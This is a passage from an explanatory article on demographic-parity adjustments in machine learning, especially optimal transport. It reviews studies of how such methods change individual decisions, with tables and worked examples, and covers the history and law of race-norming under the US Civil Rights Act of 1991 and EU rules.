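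The implied pairing can reveal a bad model. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. One model accepts everyone above 0.5. Another accepts people above 0.5 in the first group and below 0.5 in the second. Both models accept half of each group, but the second pairs people whose features are half the range apart. On either side of 0.5, it accepts everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other.

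For groups of equal size, Kim and colleagues find a model's implied pairs by sorting each group's predictions and matching equal ranks. An organisation that uses the barycenter adjustment could do the same with its raw scores and check whether the pairs that its rule treats alike are plausible counterparts.

Their own method starts with the pairing. The developer chooses it first, then trains a model with a penalty on the average difference between the predictions of paired people:

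$$E\,\big|f(x, s) - f(T(x), s')\big|,$$

where $T(x)$ is the counterpart in the other group. The model still sees everyone's original features, which helps accuracy. On US census data with a similar gap between groups, it was 83.5% accurate, compared with 81.5% for the feature repair of del Barrio and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues propose two pairings. The features-only pairing minimises the squared distance between people's features. The outcome-aware pairing adds a penalty for matching people whose recorded outcomes differ, such as someone who earns over $50,000 and someone who doesn't.

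The case for the features-only pairing is that it helps to limit gaps within parts of the population. Paired people with similar features tend to share an age group or marital status, so treating them alike also narrows the gap within those subsets. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the gap in average predictions within any subset, and the bound shrinks as the distance between paired people falls. The bound also includes a term for how differently the two groups are distributed within the subset, which the choice of pairing can't reduce.

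They compared the features-only pairing with three methods that target only the gap between whole groups. The table gives the difference between men's and women's acceptance rates within each subset, in percentage points. The models compared had the same overall gap in average predictions.

| Subset | Constrained training | Penalty on average gap | Adversarial training | Features-only pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
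| German credit, older applicants | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| German credit, younger applicants | 11.8 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Dutch census, married people | 25.8 | 37.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Dutch census, unmarried people | 6.1 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |

The differences on the German data are uncertain because the test sets had only 200 people and the pairing method's standard errors were 2 to 3 points. The Dutch results are more certain, except for the comparison with adversarial training, whose results varied widely between runs. The best method still left a gap of 20 points among married people, so the subsets that matter need to be checked even when the pairing is good.

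For the outcome-aware pairing, each relevant subset contains people with the same recorded outcome. Kim and colleagues compared the two pairings on the US census data, again with sex as the group label.

| Overall gap and pairing | Accuracy | Gap among people earning over $50,000 | Gap among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points, features only | 80.6% | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 points, outcome-aware | 81.0% | 4.3 | 1.3 |
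| 5.4 points, features only | 82.6% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 5.4 points, outcome-aware | 83.0% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The outcome-aware pairing narrowed the gap among high earners by about a point and slightly improved accuracy. But it pairs people whose features differ more, which weakens the guarantee for subsets such as age groups, and Kim and colleagues recommend the features-only pairing as the default. The outcome-aware pairing also relies on recorded outcomes, so if employers underpay women, it tends to match an underpaid woman with a less qualified man.

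Neither pairing is designed to find true counterfactuals, although Kim and colleagues prove that the features-only pairing does so in a simple linear model with normally distributed noise. If being a woman has changed someone's record a great deal, her true counterpart's record may be far from hers, and a method that matches nearby records will pair her with someone else. The features-only pairing is closer to the aim of treating similar records alike, as far as parity permits.

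### Evidence that could narrow the choice

Scores alone can't test rank preservation, but data on a trait that group membership doesn't influence can sometimes refute it. Suppose researchers have scores for everyone born in one year, along with their parents' education, which a child's sex doesn't affect. If everyone would keep their rank as the other sex, the daughters of graduates should have the same distribution of ranks among women as the sons of graduates have among men. If the daughters' average rank is 0.7 and the sons' is 0.6, matching by overall rank is wrong for some of them. Equal distributions would not prove rank preservation, since people could still swap places within each family background.

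This is consistent with Plečko and Meinshausen's statement that their assumption can't be tested. They compare a person only with people who share the causes of the feature, so if parental education is one of those causes, their version of rank matching already accounts for it. The test applies to the cruder matching by overall rank that the barycenter adjustment uses.

When a gap comes from how people judge the same work, researchers can observe the scores that work gets under both groups. They could have examiners mark the same essays under women's and men's names, then measure the correlation between the two marks. Some essays would need two marks under the same name, to separate the effect of the name from ordinary disagreement between examiners. The experiment would cover only the examiners' reactions, not any effect of sex on the writing itself.

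Without such evidence, an organisation can ask which results hold under many pairings. Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and colleagues that describes all the counterfactuals compatible with the data, and present sequential transport as a way to select one of them. If we also assume that being a woman never raised anyone's score, only 8 of the 120 pairings in the ten-score list remain. The woman on 54 must then match the man on 60, and the woman on 44 must match the man on 44 or the man on 48.

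Requiring equal treatment under all eight pairings would be too strict. The woman on 44 would need the same score as both of her possible counterparts, and similar links would force everyone except the top woman and the top man to share one score. It is more useful to find a range for each woman by averaging her score with that of each possible counterpart in turn. This gives 44 to 46 for the woman on 44, and 31 to 38 for the woman on 28. Transport gives them 46 and 31. The choice of pairing therefore changes the first woman's score by at most 2 points, but the second could be losing up to 7 points because of an assumption that can't be checked using the scores.

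## How many people are affected, and which ones

Adopting rank matching changes people's results, whether or not it finds true counterparts. Critics of parity methods argue that such changes can affect many people and that the choice of who is affected is often arbitrary. Almost all the measurements behind this criticism come from methods other than transport, and only some of the findings apply to it.

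### What transport changes at a cut-off

In the two-group example with a cut-off of 60, full alignment changes 23.9% of decisions. In group A, 24.8% of people lose acceptance, while 23.0% of group B gain it. Nobody in A gains acceptance and nobody in B loses it, because transport keeps people in the same order within their group. The cut-off accepts the highest-scoring people in each group, so if their order stays the same, a group can gain or lose acceptances but not both. No other rule that accepts the same share of each group can change fewer decisions.

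Applying a single cut-off after transport is equivalent to applying a separate cut-off to each group's raw scores (66.7 for A and 53.3 for B), so studies of group-specific cut-offs are the best available guide to how transport affects decisions. They are less useful when the score is itself the outcome, such as a salary, because transport also changes the scores of people who stay on the same side of the cut-off.

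Moving scores as little as possible in total doesn't always change the fewest decisions. In *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025) proved that, when the number of changed decisions is limited, the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates gets closest to 1 if all the changes fall on one group. If B made up only 20% of applicants, transport would accept 41.2% of each group and change 14.8% of decisions. Lowering B's cut-off until half of B passed would also give parity, but would change only 9.5%.

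Optimal transport with absolute instead of squared distance is consistent with Di Gennaro and colleagues' result. With two groups of unequal size, its barycenter is the larger group's distribution, so only the smaller group's predictions change. Di Gennaro and colleagues' result ignores accuracy, however, and changing the fewest people's predictions may make those predictions much worse.

### Five methods, five sets of people

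Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, asked whether methods with similar accuracy and parity change the same people's decisions. They trained an ordinary neural network on each of five datasets, then applied five methods for demographic parity:

- Group cut-offs choose a separate cut-off for each group.
- Reject option reverses decisions about which the model is least certain, in favour of the disadvantaged group.
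- Adversarial training pits the model against a second one that tries to guess the group from the predictions.
- Learned representation re-encodes the features to hide the group.
- Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models under a fairness penalty and picks among them at random for each prediction.

None of these methods uses optimal transport. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of people whose decisions every method changed by the number whose decisions at least one method changed. The overlap was below 9% on every dataset, and below 2% for the parity methods on the credit data.

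The overlap was lowest on the credit data partly because the two methods changed very different numbers of decisions. Group cut-offs changed about 1% and exponentiated gradient about 18%, so the overlap could not have exceeded about 6% even if exponentiated gradient had changed every decision that group cut-offs did. On the Adult census data, the same calculation gives a maximum of 45%, but the overlap was below 9%, so the methods did differ in whose decisions they changed.

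Krco and colleagues also trained each method ten times. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average percentage of people whose decision changed, and the second is the percentage whose decision changed in every run.

| Dataset | Group cut-offs | Reject option | Adversarial training | Learned representation | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 8.57 / 8.49 | 11.17 / 11.17 | 11.55 / 4.15 | 11.66 / 2.40 | 18.89 / 0.06 |
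| Bank (deposits, by age) | 3.79 / 2.72 | 1.65 / 1.65 | 8.20 / 1.18 | 8.77 / 7.28 | 9.37 / 0.16 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by race) | 15.98 / 13.52 | 13.64 / 13.64 | 16.54 / 1.51 | 24.51 / 3.25 | 31.12 / 29.70 |
| Credit (default, by sex) | 1.03 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 7.43 / 3.10 | 6.74 / 4.21 | 18.41 / 0.03 |
| Dutch census (occupation, by sex) | 18.20 / 17.32 | 47.66 / 47.66 | 20.71 / 12.96 | 25.75 / 4.57 | 27.35 / 0.01 |

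On the Adult data, group cut-offs affected nearly the same people every time. Exponentiated gradient affected more than twice as many people on average, but it affected hardly anyone in all ten runs, so whether it affected a particular person depended almost entirely on chance.

Some of the changes the table shows for exponentiated gradient come from its being a less accurate model. Its accuracy under parity on the Adult data was 77%, against 82% to 83% for the other methods for which the study reports this measure. The table's reject-option figure of 48% for the Dutch data is probably wrong, because the acceptance rates in the same study imply that the method changed about 17% of decisions.

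The acceptance rates also give an estimate of how many decisions transport would change. The original Adult model accepted 27.9% of men and 8.8% of women, and about two-thirds of the people in the data are men. A rule that preserves the ranking within each group can reach parity by changing as few as 6.4% of decisions, if it only accepts more women, or as many as 12.7%, if it only rejects more men. Keeping the total number of acceptances fixed would change 8.5%, almost the same as for group cut-offs. Transporting the same model's scores must change between 6.4% and 12.7% of decisions.

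### Who gains and who loses

On the Adult data, every parity method except exponentiated gradient worked mainly by rejecting men. At least 37% of the changes made by exponentiated gradient, and 15% of those made by learned representation, worked against parity by rejecting women or accepting men. Krco and colleagues note that such changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate. With two groups and a single cut-off, transport can only produce them if there is jitter or estimation error.

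Methods that reach the same parity can accept very different numbers of people. Learned representation accepted about 17% of men and 18% of women, adversarial training about 14% of each, and reject option about 9% of each. An applicant's chances under reject option were roughly half those under learned representation, but the two models would look alike in a report that gave only accuracy and parity.

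Krco and colleagues also found that the women whose decisions changed under learned representation differed from those whose decisions changed under adversarial training mainly in marital status, relationship status and education. But different traits distinguished the groups when the researchers retrained the methods, so these patterns don't reflect stable policies that anyone could defend or contest.

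Under most methods, the groups' overall acceptance rates in the Adult data were close, but among people under about 26, the lower rate was less than half the higher one. Optimal transport for a single attribute can also leave such gaps within parts of the population.

### When changing the order makes sense

Some parity methods change how people rank within a group. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, work out when this could be justified. They assume that each person has a fair probability of the good outcome, which bias in the data has turned into a different raw score. The ideal rule accepts everyone whose fair probability exceeds some cut-off. They prove that group-specific cut-offs on raw scores can reproduce every such rule if and only if bias has left the order within each group unchanged.

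To prove this, suppose bias has reversed the order of two people in the same group. The first has a fair chance of 0.4 and a raw score of 0.6, and the second has a fair chance of 0.5 and a raw score of 0.55. A fair cut-off of 0.45 accepts only the second person, but any raw-score cut-off that accepts the second also accepts the first. Formally, the reversal must affect more than a negligible share of people. Conversely, if the order within a group is intact, each fair cut-off corresponds to some raw-score cut-off for that group.

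Goethals and colleagues give the example of a pay gap in which women's scores are 10% lower than those of men with the same education. A cut-off of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women undoes the bias completely, and changing how the women are ranked among themselves could only introduce mistakes. They conclude that a method should reorder people within a group only if there is reason to believe that the group's order is biased.

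This result supports keeping the order within each group, but not treating people with equal ranks in different groups alike. If the fair chances are distributed differently in the two groups, the right cut-offs accept different shares of each group, so requiring equal acceptance rates is a mistake.

### How much reordering methods cause

Goethals and colleagues measured reordering on five datasets. They compared each method's scores with those of an ordinary neural network using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the results for the Adult data.

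| Method | Tau among women | Tau among men | Share accepted | Gap in acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 24.7% | 26.0 |
| Group cut-offs | 1 | 1 | 16.7% | 0.5 |
| Reject option | 1 | 1 | 39.3% | 5.5 |
| Feature repair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 17.4% | 16.4 |
| Adversarial training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 16.1% | 9.0 |
| Meta fair classifier | 0.64 | 0.66 | 17.8% | 13.9 |
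| Learned representation | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Feature repair, the method of Feldman and colleagues, is the only form of transport in either comparison. It keeps the order on each repaired feature, but a model trained on several repaired features can still rank people differently. A tau of 0.73 means about one in seven pairs of women swapped places. On the Dutch data, tau was 0.99 in both groups, so the amount of reordering depends heavily on the dataset.

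Feature repair also left most of the parity gap in place on the Adult data and widened the gap on the Dutch data from 32 to 43 percentage points. Neither result applies to transport of the final scores.

The study doesn't report how much of the reordering comes from retraining alone. Two ordinary networks with different random starting points would also rank some pairs differently, and the table doesn't include that comparison. Reordering can also be an improvement. On the Adult data, feature repair slightly improved how well the scores separated high earners from others, among both women and men. If the recorded incomes reflect the bias, though, this is weak evidence that the new order is fairer.

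A parity figure alone doesn't show how many people a method accepts. Learned representation achieved near-parity on the Adult data by accepting almost nobody, and exact parity on the Dutch data by accepting everyone. Reject option accepted 39.3% of people here but about 9% in Krco and colleagues' study of the same census data. The two teams used different software and settings, and the difference in acceptance rates could not be predicted from the method's name. Goethals and colleagues recommend comparing how well methods rank people, then setting cut-offs to suit the number of places available.

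### Decisions that depend on a random seed

Even one method on one dataset can produce many models that look equally good. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten models with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. They then applied methods meant to equalise error rates between groups rather than achieve demographic parity, and none of these methods used optimal transport.

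On data about US high-school students, the ten original models mostly gave the same predictions. After one fairness correction, predictions were still consistent for about half the students, but for 20% they were about as consistent as coin flips. On Brazilian college entrance data, correction cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. Two of the correction methods made predictions more consistent for half the students but much less consistent for the rest. Stricter correction had little effect on how much the predictions differed between models.

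Long and colleagues show how a fairness requirement can increase disagreement among acceptable models, even though it rules some models out. In one of their examples, the most accurate cut-off breaks the fairness limit, but two others, one on either side of it, satisfy the limit and are as accurate as each other. The requirement therefore replaces one best rule with two, and the result for people between the two cut-offs depends on which one the developer happens to choose.

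The barycenter theorem rules out this kind of tie for squared error, because only one adjustment of the raw scores achieves full parity with the least squared change. Long and colleagues' experiments also suggest that simpler corrections are more stable. One method, which sets group-specific cut-offs, produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students.

Transport still depends on chance, through jitter and the reference sample. In the two-group example, suppose two analysts each draw 200 people from each group, use half to estimate ranks and half to estimate quantiles, and apply a cut-off of 60 to the adjusted scores. By a standard approximation, the analysts would disagree on whether to accept about 6% of applicants. With 20,000 people from each group, they would disagree on about 0.6%. The affected applicants are near the cut-off, and each analyst still keeps everyone in order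 within their group.

The adjustment can also magnify variation in the original model's scores. The transport map for B has a slope of 1.5, so if retraining moves one B member's raw score by 2 points and leaves the group's distribution unchanged, the adjusted score moves by 3. The same change in a raw score in A moves the adjusted score by 1.5 points. The model's instability therefore changes B applicants' scores more after adjustment than before it, and A applicants' scores less.

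Long and colleagues address this by averaging the predictions of several models. They prove that the chance of two such averages differing by more than a given amount falls exponentially as the number of models grows. In their tests, averages of 17 models on the high-school data and 30 on the Brazilian data varied no more than the original models had. With transport, averaging the raw scores first and adjusting once is safer. Averaging adjusted scores can break parity, because the models may agree more closely in one group than in the other.

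### Levelling down

Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making some people worse off and no one better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods do this routinely. In their example, a cancer-screening system misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers. They then close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patient.

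Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute the problem to pursuing equality and accuracy together. Changing the decisions the model is least certain about reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of these. Changing a few in each group usually reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-off group to the other group's level. Most studies report only the gap between groups, so readers can't see whether it closed because one group gained or the other lost. In Krco and colleagues' results on the Adult dataset, reject option cut men's acceptance rate from 27.9% to 9.3% and left women's unchanged at 8.8%.

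In the two-group example, transport does not simply make A worse off, because it also raises B's acceptance rate from 2.3% to 25.2%. The 24.8% of A who lose acceptance can object to levelling down only if B could have gained without their loss, which depends on whether places are limited.

If a college has a fixed number of places, it can't admit more of B without admitting fewer of A. Most of the places A loses therefore go to B. But transport with a cut-off of 60 accepts slightly fewer people than before, so about 1.8% of A lose a place that nobody in B receives. Lowering the cut-off to 59.8 would fill those places.

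If places aren't limited, as with a screening test or a certificate, the charge is much stronger. The organisation could keep A's cut-off at 60 and set B's at 53.3. Everyone in B who gains under transport would still gain, and nobody in A would lose. The acceptance rates would be 50% and 25.2%, which isn't parity, but lowering A's rate to match B's would reject another quarter of A without helping anyone in B. The organisation could also reach parity by lowering B's cut-off to 50 and accepting half of each group.

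Mittelstadt and colleagues call this approach "levelling up". They require each group to reach a minimum rate rather than requiring equal rates, so lowering the better-off group's rate does not help meet the requirement. They showed on the Adult data that such a requirement can also produce parity, usually with a greater loss of accuracy. In the two-group example, moving all of B's scores to A's distribution and leaving A's scores unchanged would double the mean squared change, from 31.25 to 62.5.

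Levelling up premiums or salaries costs money. An insurer could charge everyone the lower of the two groups' premiums at their rank, but it would then collect less than it expects to pay in claims. Transport keeps the average premium unchanged, so if some customers pay less, others must pay more. In the French motor data, women's premiums rise on average.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified, for example to remove an entrenched advantage in competition for something scarce. They mention men's college sports programmes, whose funding most colleges couldn't afford to match for women. They reject levelling down for goods that one group can have without taking them from another, such as accurate cancer screening. This distinction seems right, but a transport algorithm has no information about which kind of good its scores distribute, so the people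 who use it have to supply that information.

### Few measurements of transport itself

Papers on optimal transport from 2025 and 2026 rarely report how many individuals it affects. Fernandes Machado and colleagues argue for keeping total movement small because this protects accuracy, and Generali Lince and colleagues bound the average error of their counterfactual method by the transport cost. Neither quantity shows how many decisions change. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), a study of face analysis and skin tone, plots each group's distribution before and after transport. The curves move closer together, but many different reorderings of individuals could produce the same curves.

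Fairness research seldom explicitly aims to change few decisions, as *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper's own method, which has that aim but doesn't use transport, changed 8% of decisions on the COMPAS data. This raised the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates from 0.60 to 0.78, while accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. For transport, the nearest evidence is Xu and Strohmer's typical changes in scores, the handful of drivers in the motor insurance study, and Zhou's tests of feature repair.

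A decisive study would start from one set of raw scores and compare transport with group cut-offs, levelling up and the other parity methods at the same acceptance rate and the same remaining gap between groups. It would repeat each comparison with new random seeds and new reference samples, and include models retrained without any fairness correction, to separate the effect of parity from ordinary instability. For each person, it would record the change in score, the change in rank within the group, and how often the decision changed. It would report gains and losses by group, age and raw score, and the actual gaps between people with the same raw score.

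Those counts would show whom the adjustment affects, but not whether it picks the right people. Researchers could check this near the cut-off by comparing the people who gained a place with those who lost one, using an outcome free of the suspected bias. In the two-group example, the adjustment picked the right people if B members with raw scores between 53.3 and 60 did at least as well as A members with raw scores between 60 and 66.7. The employer would have to hire from both sets for a trial period, because it can't observe how rejected applicants would have worked.

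## Whether the group label may be used, and what happens without it

Standard transport needs each person's group label to make a prediction. In the two-group example, a raw score of 60 becomes 55 or 70 depending only on the label. Some people think an institution should not treat applicants this way, whatever its reasons, and some laws forbid it. US employment offices did something very similar in the 1980s, until Congress banned it.

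### Test percentiles within racial groups

The US Employment Service supplied state job offices with the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of ability tests they used to choose which applicants to refer to employers. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, a critic of the score adjustments that followed, writes in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that by 1980 the Service had concluded that the battery helped predict performance in almost every job. But Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation. Employers who hired on raw scores would have taken few people from either group and risked lawsuits. From 1981, job offices therefore reported each score as a percentile within the applicant's racial group. Offices in 38 states adopted the practice.

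The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 review of the tests, describes the conversion. An office combined an applicant's results on cognitive, perceptual and coordination tests into a score for each of five families of jobs. It then used a table for the applicant's group (Black, Hispanic or "other") to convert each score to a percentile within a sample of workers from that group. The office referred applicants in order of these percentiles, and employers saw the percentiles but not the group.

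In one job family, raw scores of 283 for a Black applicant and 327 for a white applicant both became 70. Gottfredson reports that in another family, the same raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

Transport to the barycenter gives scores on a different scale from percentiles, but applicants would appear in the same order on a referral list.

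Like any reference sample, the percentile tables could also differ from the people they were applied to. They came from national samples of people who already had jobs, but the offices used them for local applicants. Across 72 jobs, the median gap between minority and other workers' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations, but it was below 0.65 in a quarter of the jobs and above 1.10 in another quarter. A single national conversion therefore adjusts scores too much in the first quarter and too little in the second.

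### Why the 1989 review backed the adjustment

In 1986, after the Justice Department threatened to sue, the Employment Service agreed not to expand the practice until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. The committee found that the test was a modest guide to performance, with an average correlation of about 0.3 between scores and supervisors' ratings. It also found that a given score predicted about the same performance in each group, or slightly overstated the performance of Black workers.

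The committee still recommended adjusting the scores because the test rejected too many able minority workers, not because the gap was false. It illustrated this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already employed. It used arbitrary cut-offs to divide them into those who passed or failed the test, and into good or poor performers on the job.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
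|---|---|---|
| Share of good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Share of those who failed who were good workers | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

The top row suggests that the test is unfair to Black carpenters, since it would have screened out half of the good ones. The bottom row suggests that it is unfair to white carpenters, since those who failed were twice as likely to be good at the job as Black carpenters who failed. If one group scores lower on average, an imperfect test produces the pattern in the top row even when its predictions are equally accurate for both groups.

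The committee also worked out how large an adjustment would give equally able workers the same chance. Let $m$ be the gap between the groups' average test scores and $r$ the correlation between scores and performance, with both measured in standard deviations. If the same line predicts performance in both groups, their average performance differs by only $rm$. Among people who perform equally well, the gap in test scores is then

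$$m - r(rm) = (1-r^2)\,m .$$

With $r = 0.3$, the adjustment is 91% of the full gap, so the committee regarded it as practically the same as using percentiles within groups. A better test would need a smaller adjustment, and a perfect test would need none. By this argument, even someone who thinks the groups really differ has reason to support near-complete alignment if the score is a poor predictor.

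With a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups, offices that used raw scores to refer the top 20% of majority applicants would have referred only 4% of minority applicants. Ranking applicants by percentile within their own group would raise this to 20%. On the committee's main assumptions, this would lower the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overstated Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such losses trivial for an employer choosing one candidate in three, but larger for one with 10 or 20 candidates per job.

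The committee was much more critical of the secrecy. Offices had not told applicants that the percentiles came from different groups, which the committee called "deceptive". Employers could easily assume that two people with the same reported score had done equally well on the test. The committee proposed reporting the group alongside each percentile, as well as the applicant's chance of performing above average. For applicants at the 50th percentile of their own group, that chance would be 40% if they were Black and 50% if they were white.

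The committee also suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would see six. Nobody would lose a referral, though everyone would face more competition for the job.

Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political preference as a scientific finding. Under the committee's standard, an unbiased but imperfect test is unfair whenever the groups' averages differ, so only a test biased towards the lower-scoring group could count as fair. Gottfredson also points out that the adjustment helps the wrong people. The test's errors harm low scorers of every race, but every Black and Hispanic applicant gets the extra points, and those who gain a referral are mostly the higher scorers among them.

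The point about who gains also applies to transport. With a cut-off of 60 in the two-group example, the members of B who gain a place have raw scores between 53.3 and 60, so an able member who scored 45 is still rejected. But the adjustment does raise the share of B's able members who are accepted, as the committee wanted. Gottfredson's point about science and politics is stronger, because the carpenters' results can't show which row of the table matters more. The committee itself accepted that technical analysis alone could not settle how to use the test fairly.

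### What Congress banned

The committee's idea of fairness entered the legislative record of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. According to Gottfredson, the sponsors of the next bill were already denying that it would lead to quotas, and they agreed to ban score adjustment when the earlier language attracted attention.

The ban is in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) publishes as Congress passed it. Those who select or refer candidates for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, apply different cut-offs or change the results in any other way because of a candidate's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

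The words about cut-offs matter because, without them, an employer could make the same decisions as with transport by setting a separate cut-off on raw scores for each group. The section has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group, or for employers who can show that a test understates that group's ability.

The same Act sets out when an employer is liable for disparate impact, the unequal results of a practice that looks neutral. Once someone shows that a test has this effect, the employer must prove that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer can also be liable for refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. An employer whose test produces a gap can therefore defend the test or replace it, but can't adjust the scores differently for each group.

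### When the adjustment works against the disadvantaged group

Within-group scoring can also harm the people whose scores it raises. The National Football League's settlement with retired players over brain injuries paid those with dementia. To decide whether a player's thinking and memory had declined enough to qualify, evaluators compared his test results with race-specific norms. The norms for Black people were lower, so a Black player with the same raw score as a white player appeared less impaired.

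Suppose the norms have averages of 50 for white players and 45 for Black players, with a standard deviation of 10 for both, and a claim requires a score at least 1.5 standard deviations below the average for the player's group. A white player with a raw score of 33 qualifies because his score is 1.7 standard deviations below the white average, but a Black player with the same score does not, because his is only 1.2 standard deviations below the Black average.

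Two former players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, challenged the practice in federal court in 2020. The league said in June 2021 that it would stop, and a judge approved a race-neutral process in March 2022. By August 2022, more than 300 Black former players whose claims had originally failed had qualified for awards or for medical treatment at the league's expense.

The employment offices and the settlement made the same kind of adjustment, based on a similar assumption, and both raised a Black person's reported standing. This helped applicants, since high scores led to jobs, but hurt players because compensation depended on low scores. If healthy Black adults average lower on a test because of differences in schooling, for example, using a single norm will wrongly classify more of them as impaired. Using a separate norm avoids that error, but it can hide a real injury in someone who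 scored well above the group's average before the injury.

### What the law settles for transport

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using optimal transport to adjust employment test scores by race or sex. More generally, the Act makes an employment practice unlawful if race or sex was a motivating factor, even when other factors also played a part. Lawyers call this disparate treatment.

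Section 106 doesn't make clear whether a model's rating of a CV counts as an "employment related test", or whether an employer alters results "on the basis of" race by using race to train a model that never sees an applicant's race. It doesn't cover salaries, loans or insurance, but other laws restrict the use of group labels in those areas.

In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step changed the 1991 Act. They reduce the pressure on firms to narrow gaps between groups, but they don't make it legally safer to adjust scores by group.

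EU law also distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected characteristic and applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group. It allows some positive action, but in 2000 the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex ahead of a better-qualified candidate of the other sex. If raw scores measure qualifications, a transport rule that prefers a member of group B who scored 54 to a member of group A who scored 65 faces the same difficulty.

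Insurance has a stricter rule for sex. Under a 2004 directive, an insurer's use of sex in its calculations must not lead to different premiums for individuals, and in 2011 the Court struck down the exception for differences supported by statistics. As in the two salary examples, transport can remove a premium difference caused by the model's use of sex, but if the model ignores sex, transport can create a difference between a man and a woman with otherwise identical files. Demographic parity between the sexes is therefore not the same as the gender-neutral pricing the directive requires.

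Data protection is a further obstacle when the label is ethnicity. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit a method that needs labels only during development, whereas standard transport needs every new applicant's label for as long as the system runs.

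### Parity through other features

Restrictions on using the group label make group-blind parity attractive, and this too has a precedent in testing. After a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois agreed to build its licensing exams for insurance agents, where possible, from questions on which Black and white candidates' success rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. The test designers used race to choose the questions but not to score the candidates. A member of the National Academies committee who also advised Illinois reported that the gap narrowed only modestly. The committee rejected the approach, partly because it tended to discard the questions most closely related to the overall score.

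In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2017) showed how group-blind parity in machine learning can affect individuals. They simulated 2,000 job applicants, among whom men averaged 11 years' experience and women 5. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on experience, and an applicant with 12 years had about a 99% chance of a job. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in past hiring.

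Lipton and colleagues then trained a standard group-blind method to equalise hiring rates. It raised women's hiring rate to about 105% of men's, but did so by favouring applicants with long hair. Several women with at least 12 years' experience were rejected because their hair was short, when they would otherwise have been hired, and several less experienced men were hired because their hair was long.

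The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the women's admissions as rejections. The other features gave only weak clues to gender. Given a random woman and a random man, a model using those features would correctly identify the woman 59% of the time. Even so, in the half of the data kept for testing, the group-blind method took places away from 43 people, and five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

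*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the method in this case favours applicants to subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman is then at a disadvantage if she enters a field with few women, and this incentive could help to keep the field male-dominated.

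Lipton and colleagues proved that a group-blind rule can't be more accurate than group-specific cut-offs that accept the same share of each group. Once those shares are fixed, the most accurate choice is to accept the people in each group who are most likely to succeed, and any other choice replaces some of them with less promising members of the same group. Group-specific cut-offs can also be set so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place because of the correction.

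They compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The table shows the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means equal rates. The cut-offs in the last column give predictions that are as accurate as the group-blind method's.

| Prediction and groups | Original model | Group-blind method | Group-specific cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
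| High income, by sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing, by marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving, by marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Some of these failures are specific to this method, which only approximates the parity requirement. On the credit data, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 74% and slightly widened the gap. Later methods do better, but they can't avoid changing the order of people within groups.

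### Why the order has to break

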